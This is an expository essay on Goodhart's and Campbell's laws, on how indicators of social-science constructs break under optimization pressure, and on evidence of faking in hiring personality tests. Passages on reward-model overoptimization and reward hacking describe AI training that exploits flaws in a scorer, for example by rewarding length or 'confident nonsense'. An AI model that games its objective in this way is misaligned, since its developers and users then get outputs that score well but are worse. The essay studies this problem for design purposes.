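# Choosing social-science constructs whose indicators resist optimization pressure

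## Constructs, indicators and what happens when a measure becomes a target

In the social sciences, a construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as conscientiousness, poverty or hostility between political parties. Researchers infer it from indicators, observable quantities such as questionnaire answers, test scores and recorded actions. Designers of AI systems have begun to borrow constructs and their indicators, and to train or rank systems to improve those indicators. Two observations from the 1970s, Campbell's law and Goodhart's law, give reason to expect that an indicator loses some of its meaning when it becomes a target.

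An employer who wants a fitter workforce cannot observe fitness directly, but can collect step counts from wristbands, time staff over two kilometres, or ask them how fit they feel. To test whether step counts are a good indicator of fitness, the employer might compare them with an outcome they should predict, such as illness over the next five years. The correlation between an indicator and such an outcome is its criterion validity. Suppose this correlation is fairly high, and the employer starts paying a bonus to everyone who averages 10,000 steps a day. The bonus puts optimization pressure on the step count. Optimization pressure is the force with which people or a training process push an indicator up because something depends on it. Some staff will walk more, while others will shake their wristbands to add steps. Shaking the wristband is gaming, which means raising an indicator without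 raising the construct it stands for.

A correlation can miss such errors. If every wristband added 2,000 steps a day, the correlation between step count and illness would not change, but the bonus would go to people who had not earned it. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that people who define validity as a correlation with a criterion tend to leave out this kind of constant bias.

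### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

The same paper contains what social scientists now call Campbell's law. Campbell wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be to distort and corrupt the activity it was meant to track. He spoke of "laws" in the plural, and the sentence does contain two claims, one about the indicator and one about the activity.

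His police example shows both. Some American cities judged their police departments by clearance rates, the share of crimes solved. Officers corrupted this indicator by not recording complaints, or by recording them only once they had solved the case, which was hard to detect because nobody else kept a record of the complaints. The indicator also corrupted justice, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, which improved the clearance rate. The sociologist whose fieldwork Campbell used believed that many of these confessions were false. Among the employer's staff, shaking the wristband corrupts the indicator, and the indicator corrupts the exercise when a keen swimmer gives up swimming because the wristband does not count lengths.

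An indicator can also stay accurate, without anyone falsifying a count, while the process behind it deteriorates. When employment offices rated their staff by the number of people placed in jobs, the staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected those who most needed help. In one story, Soviet nail factories made the largest nails when their target was weight and the smallest when it was the number of nails.

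Campbell admitted that his evidence was "predominantly anecdotal". One of his examples compares Chicago's voting figures with its census figures. People trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right to, even though the vote had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any. Jobs, money and power had long depended on votes, whereas nobody had used the census for political decisions until shortly before he wrote. If he was right, an indicator's trustworthiness depends as much on what people stand to gain or lose from it as on the care taken in collecting it.

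Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to managing money, and *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975, reprinted 1984), by the economist Charles Goodhart, described the experience that followed as troublesome. Several central banks in those years had picked monetary quantities with a stable relationship to inflation and made them targets. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recounts that in most cases the relationship then broke down. Goodhart's formulation was that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line", he said in a recollection that a central-banking blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018). The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 are an obvious rival explanation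 for the breakdowns. In the same recollection, Goodhart granted that some weakening was to be expected in such years, but found it remarkable that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the quantities the banks had chosen as targets.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the best-known version of Goodhart's law in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Both her wording and Goodhart's describe the collapse of a statistical relationship. Campbell's law adds that the thing measured is damaged too. A designer who guards only against Goodhart's problem will check whether the step counts are still accurate but may never ask what happened to the swimmers.

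### How the link between indicator and construct breaks

Neither law gives a mechanism. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The first two arise from selecting extreme scores.

The regressional case requires only a noisy indicator. Suppose the indicator is M = G + error, where G is the construct. Someone with a very high M probably has both a high G and a large positive error. If fitness and error are both normally distributed around zero with equal variance, a person whose step count puts them at M has an expected fitness of only M/2. An employer who recruits a running team from the people with the highest step counts still gets fitter people than by choosing at random, but they are less fit than their step counts suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about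 agents that are part of the world they act in, compares this to drafting basketball players on height alone. It calls this the easiest form to correct, because anyone who knows how noisy the indicator is can discount the scores.

How much harm selection does depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same equation and finds only a weak effect when errors are normally distributed. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the construct has, very large errors are more common than very large values of the construct, and the correlation between M and G turns negative among the top values of M. In the example, a few broken wristbands that log 200,000 steps a day would top the list, and higher counts would be more likely to come from faulty wristbands.

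Extremal breakdown occurs when selection leads to extreme values at which the old relationship no longer holds. If the employer's data come from people who walk between 3,000 and 12,000 steps, they contain no information about someone who walks 45,000, who may well be injured. A curve can look straight over the observed range. The instrument itself may also fail beyond a limit, as a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Manheim and Garrabrant note that people usually approximate complex systems from "observations of the non-optimized system space", meaning observations made before anyone tried to optimize the system.

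Causal breakdown happens when someone acts on an indicator that correlates with the construct but does not cause it. People who own running shoes are fitter on average, because an interest in sport leads both to exercise and to buying the shoes. An employer who gives everyone running shoes in good faith will raise shoe ownership to 100 per cent but barely improve fitness. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same problem in AI training. A reward model is trained to predict human judgements, and its score is then used to train another model. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, the reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality, and selecting on its score then yields longer answers that are no better.

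In the adversarial case, another party with its own aims deliberately breaks the link. Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law in this category. They illustrate it with the story, perhaps legendary, that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. In a documented case, the American bank Wells Fargo used cross-selling, the sale of further products to existing customers, as a measure of lasting customer relationships. Thomas and Uminsky report that employees under intense pressure to raise the figure opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts without the customers' consent.

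Only the last of these mechanisms requires an agent that deliberately manipulates the measure, while selection and misplaced causes can do damage without anyone intending it. This matters for AI systems because training adjusts a model's parameters to improve some measure, which makes the measure a target by definition, as Thomas and Uminsky point out. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* expected no adversarial effects from the models it used in 2022 because it judged them too weak to manipulate their own score, and it warned that its results might not carry over to stronger models.

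### A recipe for turning a construct into an AI objective

In *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms*, Bernstein, Christin and colleagues (2023) proposed a general way of giving AI systems goals from the social sciences. They argued that feed algorithms already embed values, mostly individual enjoyment and stimulation. Social scientists have spent decades defining and measuring societal values, using questionnaires and codebooks that tell human raters what to look for. Bernstein and colleagues consider these tools precise enough to translate into software.

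Their method has four steps. The designer identifies a construct that measures the value of interest, translates it into an automated model, tests the model's accuracy against validated human annotations, and integrates the model into the algorithm. In the worked example, the construct is antidemocratic attitudes, which a published survey scale divides into eight variables, including support for partisan violence. The designer turns the survey's definition of that variable into an instruction for a large language model to rate a post from 1 to 3, depending on whether it shows such support, contains partisan name-calling, and contains emotion or exaggeration. Expert annotators rate posts by hand using the same criteria, and the designer checks that the model's ratings agree with theirs. The ranking algorithm can then use the score.

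The recipe has had some success. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2024) reported lower partisan animosity in feed experiments that followed it, and *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) extends the approach to values that users choose. In a companion article, *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, 2023), Bernstein and his co-authors ask whether similar strategies could shape AI systems more broadly.

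The accuracy test uses posts written before anyone gained or lost by the score. This is low-stakes validation, which means testing an indicator on people or texts that gain nothing from a high score, like checking wristbands on volunteers before the employer has announced a bonus. The result may be correct for those posts, but it is weak evidence about posts written once the score decides who gets an audience. Writers then have a reason to adapt, and a text-generating model trained on the score would adapt too. The test also compares the model only with the annotators, so it does not show whether the annotators' ratings continue to track the attitude itself.

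Bernstein and colleagues recognised part of this problem. They wrote that a gap always remains between a value and its "operational surrogate", that this gap can be open to reward hacking (an algorithm's exploitation of flaws in its own objective), and that publishing an algorithm's values might help bad actors to game it. They also recommended regular monitoring with surveys, behavioural traces and models. But monitoring finds a failure after it has happened. Failures are easiest to avoid when the designer identifies the construct. At that step, the recipe relies on a record of repeated study and testing, most of which will have come from people with nothing to gain from a high score. What should a designer ask about a construct before choosing it, besides how well its indicators performed when nobody was trying to raise the score?

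### Four properties to compare

Constructs differ in how many indicators they have and in how independent those indicators are. Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959) gave the classic reason for measuring one construct by several methods. It argued that every test is a "trait-method unit", whose score depends partly on the trait and partly on how the trait is measured. A fitness questionnaire, for example, reflects both the respondent's fitness and their tendency to exaggerate it, and more such questions cannot separate the two. Adding a method with different faults can help, because exaggeration cannot easily explain agreement between a questionnaire and a timed run. For the same reason, two measures of one trait should agree better than measures of different traits that share a method.

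Two measures of the same construct often agree less than measures of different constructs taken by the same method. In data from 1934 that Campbell and Fiske re-examined, schoolchildren's ratings of one another for courtesy and for honesty correlated at .74, while peer ratings of courtesy and a word-association test of courtesy correlated at .13. The word test was unreliable, which accounts for some of the gap, but the children's ratings of both traits evidently reflected something general about each classmate.

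Campbell and Fiske proposed their remedy for error in honest data, and it may not also protect against gaming. In 1976 Campbell wrote cautiously that many commentators, including himself, assumed that using several imperfect indicators would alleviate the problem, but that one earlier critic of performance measures doubted it. Thomas and Uminsky recommend a slate of metrics, arguing that several are harder to game at once. They cite a law firm that replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses, but report no test of their advice. The benefit must depend largely on how independent the indicators are. If an employer collects step counts from both a wristband and a phone, an employee can raise both counts by shaking the two devices together.

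Another property is how hard an indicator is to fake, meaning how hard it is to raise without the underlying quality. A two-kilometre run time is hard to fake if a timekeeper records it, but easy if the runner reports it by email. The difficulty therefore depends partly on who is watching, as it did with the police complaints that nobody else recorded.

This distinction is separate from the one between self-report and behaviour. A self-report is what respondents say about themselves, and a behavioural indicator comes from what someone does. People can usually change what they say with little effort, and Campbell expected that once opinion surveys helped to decide the fate of local services, there would be campaigns to make people answer in a particular way and something like ballot-box stuffing. But people can also fake behaviour, for instance by shaking a wristband. English hospitals in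 the 2000s had targets for waiting times in emergency departments, and some met them by keeping patients queuing in ambulances. Thomas and Uminsky note that hospitals officially saw 90 per cent of patients within four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients in a survey said they had been seen in that time. Here a self-report with no reward attached served as an audit measure, a second measure of the same construct used to check the first. Patients may misremember a wait, but they had less reason than the hospitals to understate it.

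Lastly, indicators differ in how much they depend on wording. A text-surface marker is an indicator computed from the wording of a text, such as a count of negative words or a classifier's score. If the employer scored exercise diaries for vigour, employees would soon write "a gruelling run" instead of "a run". Bernstein and colleagues hold that word lists capture few values well, and a language model given a definition can capture much more than a list can. Yet two of the three factors in their example prompt, name-calling and emotion or exaggeration, are largely matters of style, and the top rating requires them as well as support for violence. The published rules provide no rating for a message that endorses violence calmly and politely. A writer who wanted to keep an audience could remove the insults and exclamation marks and leave the threat in.

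## A model of why the best indicator without pressure can be the worst under it

An employer who wants a fitter workforce could measure fitness with a questionnaire about exercise and stamina, or with a yearly two-kilometre run timed by an observer. Staff with nothing to gain answer the questionnaire honestly, and most of them know roughly how fit they are. The run is noisier, because a cold or a hot afternoon can slow anyone by a minute. A low-stakes validation would therefore favour the questionnaire. We can use a simple model to calculate how large a bonus would reverse that ranking.

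### Quality, noise and gaming ability

In the model, each person has a true quality t, here fitness. Their score also contains noise e (honest error and luck). People differ in gaming ability g, which is how readily they raise their score without raising t. Both t and g have a variance of 1, and t, g and e are independent. The model combines elements of two economic theories. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, treat what an observer sees as a natural level of behaviour plus a response to incentives, which varies from person to person. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, adds that the natural level is a noisy sign of quality.

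Let s be the stakes, meaning the reward for each extra point of score, and let c be the cost of faking a given indicator. Someone who inflates their score by d points gains sd. Assume that this inflation costs them cd²/(2g). Because the cost is quadratic, the first exaggeration is nearly free and each further one costs more. Nobody questions a colleague who claims to jog on Sundays, but a claim to run a marathon every month invites questions. A larger g makes any amount of inflation cheaper. People stop inflating when one more point would cost as much as it brings in. The marginal gain is s and the marginal cost is cd/g, so they choose

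d = (s/c)g.

This derivation needs g to be positive. Frankel and Kartik show that the same formula follows if everyone faces the same costs but some people want the reward more than others. Gaming ability can therefore stand for opportunity, skill, greed or a lack of scruples. The observed score is

x = t + e + (s/c)g.

The covariance of x with t is 1, the variance of t, because e and g are unrelated to t. The variance of x is the sum of the variances of its three parts. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

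corr(x, t) = 1/√(1 + var(e) + (s/c)²).

Noise and gaming lower the correlation in the same way, but only the gaming term grows with the stakes.

In this example, the questionnaire has little noise (var(e) = 0.25) and is easy to fake (c = 0.5). The timed run, a behavioural indicator, is noisier (var(e) = 1) but hard to fake (c = 5). Their correlations with true fitness are as follows.

| Stakes s | Questionnaire | Timed run |
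|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.68 |

The run becomes the better indicator above about s = 0.44, where the questionnaire's noise and gaming together equal the run's (0.25 + 4s² = 1 + 0.04s²). If nobody could fake the run, this crossover would move only to 0.43. The crossover depends almost entirely on how easy the questionnaire is to fake and how much more accurate than the run it is at s = 0.

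A study with no stakes cannot detect this weakness. When s is zero, the gaming term disappears whatever the value of c, so the correlation depends on the noise and not on how hard the indicator is to fake. A larger sample would estimate the 0.89 more precisely but would not help the employer predict the 0.44. To learn c, researchers have to observe people who have something to gain, as a field experiment on phone use did.

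At s = 1, the questionnaire's correlation with gaming ability is 0.87, almost as high as its correlation with fitness used to be. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, derive the same shift in a more general model. As the stakes rise, people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about how they would naturally act. They also find that showing the actions to more observers can leave the existing observers less well informed. For example, if an insurer began to set premiums by the employer's questionnaire, staff would have more reason to inflate their answers, and the employer would also learn less from those answers.

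### When everyone games, and when only some do

Suppose everyone has the same gaming ability, with g = 1. At s = 1, every questionnaire score rises by two points, which leaves the ranking and the 0.89 correlation with fitness unchanged. An employer who knows the model can subtract the two points. Ball proves that, with several indicators, a decision-maker can likewise anticipate the distortion and recover the undistorted values if people do not differ in their ability to distort.

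Equal gaming still does harm if the employer pays everyone above a fixed score, for the same reason as the wristbands that all added 2,000 steps. It also does harm when the scale has a maximum. On a questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5, people whose honest answers would be 4 or 5 may all answer 5, and no later correction can separate the two groups. Frankel and Kartik discuss this possibility for tests with a maximum score. The simple model leaves it out because its scores have no upper limit.

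A stronger assumption is that gaming ability is unrelated to quality. Frankel and Kartik give examples where the two probably go together and others where they probably conflict. Pupils from richer homes may have both a better education and more help preparing for a test, while online sellers who pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. In the fitness example with s = 1, a correlation of 0.5 between g and t would leave the questionnaire's correlation with t at 0.74, marginally above the run's 0.73. If the correlation between g and t were −0.5, the questionnaire's correlation with t would be exactly zero, while the run's would still be 0.66. A designer therefore needs some idea of who will fake an indicator before relying on one that is easy to fake.

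The faking cost c is also the same for everyone in the model. In the signalling theory that the economist Michael Spence founded in 1973, people of higher quality find it easier to produce a high score. Frankel and Kartik explain that pressure then need not destroy any information, because an observer can infer each person's quality from their score. A run comes close to meeting this condition if unfit people find each second of improvement harder than fit people do. A questionnaire does not meet it, because ticking the highest box takes everyone the same effort.

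### More questions or different methods

A common way to improve a questionnaire is to add items. Averaging ten similar items with independent noise reduces the noise variance from 0.25 to 0.025. At zero stakes, this raises the correlation with fitness from 0.89 to 0.99. At s = 1, it raises the correlation only from 0.436 to 0.446. The correlation can't exceed 1/√5, or about 0.45, however many items the employer adds, because the average still contains all of 2g.

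This calculation assumes that a respondent decides once how much to exaggerate and applies that amount to every item. The assumption suits questionnaires well, because someone who has worked out that the employer likes vigorous people needs little further effort to appear vigorous on each later question.

Two indicators help more if the people who are good at gaming one aren't especially good at gaming the other. The employer might add a report from each person's manager. Some staff will be good at flattering themselves on paper, and others will have a manager who owes them a favour. If the report is as noisy and as easy to fake as the questionnaire, but people's ability to game it is independent of their ability to game the questionnaire, averaging the two halves the variance from both noise and gaming, and the average has a correlation of 0.57 at s = 1. An average of four such indicators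 matches the timed run, at 0.70.

The correlation of 0.57 applies when people game each indicator as hard as if it carried the full reward, for example because each also has its own bonus. If there is only one bonus, and it depends on the average, a point of inflation on either indicator earns half as much. People then inflate each one half as much, provided that faking one does not make the other easier or harder to fake, and the correlation rises to 0.78. Using several indicators can therefore protect a construct by weakening the incentive to inflate each one, as well as by averaging out people's unequal abilities to inflate them. Items that all respond to a single decision to exaggerate provide neither protection.

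A validation study can also lead a designer to give good indicators the wrong weights. If the employer combines the questionnaire and the run, the most accurate weights are inversely proportional to their error variances. Without stakes, these are 80 per cent for the questionnaire and 20 per cent for the run, which give a correlation of 0.91. At s = 1, with independent gaming abilities and full stakes on each, the best weights are almost exactly reversed and give 0.74. An employer who kept the original weights would get 0.52, which is worse than using the run alone.

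### Giving a manipulable indicator less weight

So far the stakes have been fixed, but an employer who gives a score less influence on the bonus also gives people less reason to inflate it. In Frankel and Kartik's model of this effect, a designer gives each person an allocation, such as a bonus, equal to βx plus a constant. The designer wants the allocation to match that person's natural level as closely as possible. People inflate their score in proportion to β, the weight the designer puts on it.

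In their numerical example, the natural level and the gaming ability each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, and there is no other noise. A naive designer looks at data from before the rule existed, when scores equalled natural levels, and sets the weight β to 1. People respond, the scores become less informative, and a new regression gives a lower weight. If the designer keeps re-estimating until the rule fits the behaviour it produces, β reaches 0.68. The best weight is lower still, at 0.59. By their formula, the mean squared error is about 0.32 at a weight of 0.68 and 0.29 at 0.59. Under the naive rule it is at least 1, which is the error from ignoring the scores and giving everyone the average.

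The gap between 0.68 and 0.59 exists because a designer who re-estimates takes the current amount of gaming as given. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 makes slightly worse use of the existing data, but this loss is tiny near the best fit. The lower weight also reduces gaming, which makes all the data more informative, and that gain is larger than the loss.

This advice is hard to follow for long. Once the weight is 0.59, a regression on the new scores gives 0.74, and an analyst will recommend raising the weight. If the designer agrees, people game more and accuracy falls back. The benefit depends on the designer committing to use the data less than the latest analysis seems to justify. Where many employers or banks compete, each has little reason to hold back, because it gains by using the information fully, while the extra gaming harms them all.

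Ball suggests a way round this when there are several indicators. An intermediary, such as a credit-scoring company, sees them all and gives the decision-maker only a combined score, so the decision-maker cannot raise the weight of any one indicator. Compared with a regression on the distorted data, the best combined score gives some indicators less weight, to discourage distortion, and others more, to keep the score right on average. When the indicators have unrelated errors, the most underweighted are those that were accurate before the pressure and that people differ widely in their ability to distort, such as the questionnaire in the fitness example.

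Both theories cover only linear rules and assume that people know the rule and respond to it optimally. Frankel and Kartik describe their model as deliberately stylised and their point as qualitative. The direction of the adjustment is therefore more useful to a designer than the figure of 0.59.

### Effort that moves away and effort that improves

An employee who spends the evening shaking a wristband has less time to swim. The model so far leaves out this effect, because it assumes that people can distort the questionnaire without changing anything else they do. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard analysis of this problem in 1991. In their model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, and effort on one makes effort on another harder. Stronger rewards for one task therefore usually draw effort away from the rest. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) explain in *Gaming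 and strategic opacity in incentive provision* that an employer who cares about a task that is hard to measure may have to offer weak rewards for every task, including those that are easy to measure.

This gives a reason for Campbell's second claim, that a target damages the activity as well as the indicator. If the employer rewards running times and staff give up strength training to run more, their times are accurate and they really are faster. Running time may still correlate with overall fitness even as the workforce gets weaker. An indicator that is hard to fake does not prevent this, because the harder it is to fake, the more staff have to earn the reward through real effort on the thing measured.

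Real effort can also be what the employer wants. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan wrote in 2019 about scoring rules that people can satisfy partly through effort worth encouraging. Frankel and Kartik distinguish their model from that work because it treats all manipulation as gaming. If a quarter of every point by which people raise their score at s = 1 instead comes from a real gain in fitness, the correlation between the questionnaire's score and people's new fitness is 0.78 rather than 0.44. If half of each point is real, the correlation is 0.93, higher than with no stakes, because those who respond most to the bonus also become fitter.

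Such figures depend on everyone mixing improvement and gaming in the same proportion. They also make the questionnaire look better than it is, because ticking a higher box does not make anyone fitter. People can improve their time in a run by training, and there are few other ways to improve it if the timekeeper is honest. The behavior a reward encourages therefore depends on the indicator, and a validation study of people with no reward cannot show that either.

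A designer's aim may also change. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* considers a school that selects pupils by a test. If the ability to prepare for a test also predicts success in later courses, the school has some interest in that ability itself. If that interest is strong enough, the school should give the score more weight than repeated re-estimation would suggest. *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms* (2020) replaces the aim of accurate prediction with that of finding the evaluation that produces the highest total quality in a population whose members change their features in response. This evaluation need not be the most accurate one.

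### Keeping the scoring rule opaque

People can only game a rule that they know or can guess, which is a reason to keep it secret. Ederer and colleagues trace this idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they could not predict which part the exam would cover. After English hospitals gamed their published indicators, two British academics proposed in 2004 to make performance assessment more random. The magazine *U.S. News* signalled that it would reveal less about its ranking of law schools, some of which had created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

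Ederer and colleagues extend Holmström and Milgrom's model to find out when the benefits of opacity outweigh its drawbacks. Each worker has two tasks. Some workers find the first easier and some the second, and workers know which kind they are but the employer does not. The employer wants reasonable effort on both tasks. If the pay formula is linear and workers know its weights, no contract, or choice of contracts, can get both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks. The employer can instead announce two formulas, one favouring each task, and toss a coin after the work is done to decide which applies. A worker who dislikes risk will then balance the two tasks so that their pay depends less on the toss.

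Workers dislike this uncertainty, so the employer has to pay them to bear it. For any such lottery, some transparent contract produces the same total effort with less risk, but the worker divides that effort less evenly. Ederer and colleagues prove that transparency is better if the worker has no hidden preference, does not mind risk much, or does work in which the employer gains little from balanced effort. Opacity is better when, for example, the hidden preference is slight, because a little uncertainty is then enough to even out the effort.

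The transparency objection to secret rules is that people have a claim to know how an institution judges them. An employee who loses a bonus under a secret rule cannot find an error in the calculation, and outsiders cannot check whether the rule treats some groups unfairly. An organisation can also use gaming as an excuse to protect a trade secret. Secrets also leak unevenly. If a few employees learn the weights from a friend in the personnel department, differences in gaming ability increase, and those differences are what destroys information in the model above.

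The objection applies less to the scheme that Ederer and colleagues analysed, in which the worker knows both formulas and the odds but not the result of the toss. An employer could publish a list of ten fitness tests, announce that two of them will count, and draw the two in public at the end of the year. Anyone could then check the result. This would help only if the tests require different preparation. A random draw from a hundred questionnaire items would achieve little, because respondents could exaggerate in the same way on all of them.

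Random weights also lose their effect on an AI system trained to maximise its average score, because such training is not risk-averse. If a coin flip decides which of two linear formulas counts, the system maximises their average, just as it would if the designer had published that average as a fixed rule.

### When a training process searches for high scores

A training process can generate many texts or adjust many parameters and keep whatever scores highest, which selects for error as well as quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* studies this case with the equation for a noisy indicator, M = G + error. Across all candidates, the correlation between M and G is 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is the variance of the error divided by that of the goal, the same formula as for the questionnaire at zero stakes. Optimizing harder means keeping a smaller fraction of the candidates,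 and the result depends on errors too rare to affect the overall correlation.

Suppose the quality of texts is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An automatic scorer measures quality perfectly, except that it adds 10 points to the one text in 10,000 that contains some quirk of wording. The correlation between score and quality is 0.995. If a system writes 100 texts and keeps the one with the highest score, that text will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. If the system writes 100,000 texts, about ten will contain the quirk, and one of those will almost certainly get the highest score. That text will on average be only about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, no better than the best of ten ordinary texts. Because this quirk always adds the same amount, a far larger search would slowly improve the result again. When the errors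 follow a power law, they have no maximum size, and a larger search does not bring this recovery.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* works out several such cases, assuming that the indicator's error is independent of the quality it measures. If quality has a fixed maximum and the errors follow an exponential distribution, selecting for higher scores raises quality up to a point and then has no further effect. For errors with thicker tails, the paper's rule of thumb is that selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation between indicator and quality. The rule does not apply to normally distributed errors. With a correlation of 0.9, it means keeping at least roughly the best half of the candidates. Choosing the best 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, and few social-science indicators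 reach even 0.9.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that goal and error are independent. They call the outcome benign if goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error. In that case, the correlation between measure and goal tends towards zero among the top scores, but the goal keeps rising. An analyst who looked only at the falling correlation would give up a useful measure too early.

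The other case is much less reassuring. The goal is never negative and follows an exponential distribution, while the errors have a heavy tail and tend to be largest where the goal is lowest. Selecting on the measure then drives the goal down to its minimum. If the errors were independent of the same kind of goal, hard optimization would only stop helping. When they are dependent, a heavier tail slows the decline, so a designer can't judge the danger from the thickness of the tail alone and also needs to know whether bad candidates produce the largest errors, as they would if a scorer gave its highest marks to confident nonsense.

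Standard checks can miss this pattern. The 2024 paper gives an example in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, so a scorer would look unbiased and equally precise for good and bad texts. The errors differ only in their tails, which are thickest for the worst candidates. Optimization can then lower the expected value of the goal without limit.

Averaging several scorers should help if they make different errors, which is the reasoning behind ensembles of reward models. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave the theory of combining measures to future work and call for studies of how common heavy-tailed errors are in real applications.

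Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude from this line of research that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimization turns harmful, and they argue for a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI systems. They consider the harmful case a plausible default because they think the actual errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. This argument about likelihood does not rest on measured errors. Their claim that the harmful point can't be predicted is easier to accept, because in the quirk example, a designer who validated the scorer on 1,000 texts would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing no faulty score.

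## Conscientiousness and emotional intelligence in hiring

Job applicants have much more reason to give flattering answers on a personality questionnaire than employees who fill in the same one for a research project. Psychologists have compared the two settings for decades, sometimes with the same people in both, so hiring offers the most direct evidence on how well an indicator's results in low-stakes validation predict its performance in use.

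Most of this research concerns the Big Five, a widely used set of personality traits: conscientiousness, emotional stability, extraversion, agreeableness and openness to experience. Conscientious people are orderly and hard-working, so the trait appeals to almost any employer. The usual indicator is a self-report, in which respondents mark on a Likert scale how far they agree with statements such as "I finish what I start". Most applicants can probably tell which answers the employer prefers.

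### How far applicants inflate their scores

*A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) combined 33 studies that compared job applicants with non-applicants. The applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability, but only 0.13 higher on openness and 0.11 higher on extraversion. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, a gap (d) of 0.45 means that the average applicant outscores 67 per cent of non-applicants. A gap of 0.11 means 54 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected if there were no gap.

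For some jobs, such as sales, the order of the gaps changed substantially, which suggests that applicants exaggerated the traits they thought the job called for. Real applicants seem to exaggerate about half as much as people told to pose as ideal candidates. *Faking and the Validity of Personality Tests* (Huber, Kuncel and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments in which participants took the test both honestly and while posing. Their conscientiousness scores were 0.89 standard deviations higher when they posed, and their emotional stability scores were 0.93 higher.

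Comparing applicants with employees has a weakness, because they are different people. Employees have passed one selection, some of those who disliked the work have left, and the rest may answer a research questionnaire carelessly. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* avoids this problem by combining 20 studies in which the same people took a test once as applicants and once with little at stake. Their scores as applicants were moderately higher and slightly less spread out. The effect was stronger in studies where the application came first.

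If every applicant raised their conscientiousness score by 0.45 standard deviations, the ranking would stay the same, as in the model. But the average would rise by the same amount if 30 per cent of applicants raised their scores by 1.5 standard deviations and the rest answered honestly. Suppose honest scores are normally distributed, the fakers are neither more nor less conscientious than the others, and the employer hires the top tenth. About 86 per cent of those hired would then be fakers. Applicants' scores would still correlate at .82 with the scores they would have received for honest answers, so the correlation can be fairly high even when most of the people hired exaggerated. In *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests*, Tett and Simonet (2021) cite simulations in which faking on this scale severely compromised a test's construct validity, or how well it measures the intended trait.

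The scenario would also widen the spread of scores by about a fifth, whereas real applicants' scores are, if anything, closer together. One likely reason is that people who are low on a trait have the most room to exaggerate it, as Tett and Simonet point out, while someone whose honest answer is already 5 out of 5 has none. If inflation is greatest among the least conscientious, with a correlation of −0.4 between inflation and the trait, a test can lose about a third of its correlation with conscientiousness while the spread of scores stays the same. An employer who checked only the spread would therefore miss the problem.

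Researchers have also looked directly for changes in rank order. In one study that Tett and Simonet describe, Griffith and colleagues retested successful applicants six months after they started work. Some who had scored high on conscientiousness as applicants now scored lower, and the later scores would have led to substantially different hiring decisions. Faking may not explain all of this, because people picked for high scores on a noisy test tend to score lower when retested.

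### How much predictive validity survives

An employer may care more about whether the scores still predict job performance than about the ranking. *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low-Stakes and High-Stakes Employment Settings* (Loy, Christiansen and colleagues) combines studies from both settings. The average criterion validity was .17 in 20 low-stakes studies with 8,883 participants, and .13 in 215 high-stakes studies with 68,372. The two groups of studies also differed in other ways, such as the jobs and tests they covered. In matched samples, which allow a closer comparison, the validity was .27 with low stakes and .12 with high stakes.

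*Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion-Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, a meta-analysis by Speer, Delacruz and colleagues, also compares matched samples. It covers 80 pairs, each with one honest sample and one motivated to make a good impression. The motivated respondents were real applicants in 25 pairs and had been instructed to make a good impression in the other 55. Validity in the motivated samples was between 64 and 72 per cent of that in the honest samples, depending on the trait. The loss was largest for conscientiousness and emotional stability, the two traits on which applicants outscore other people most.

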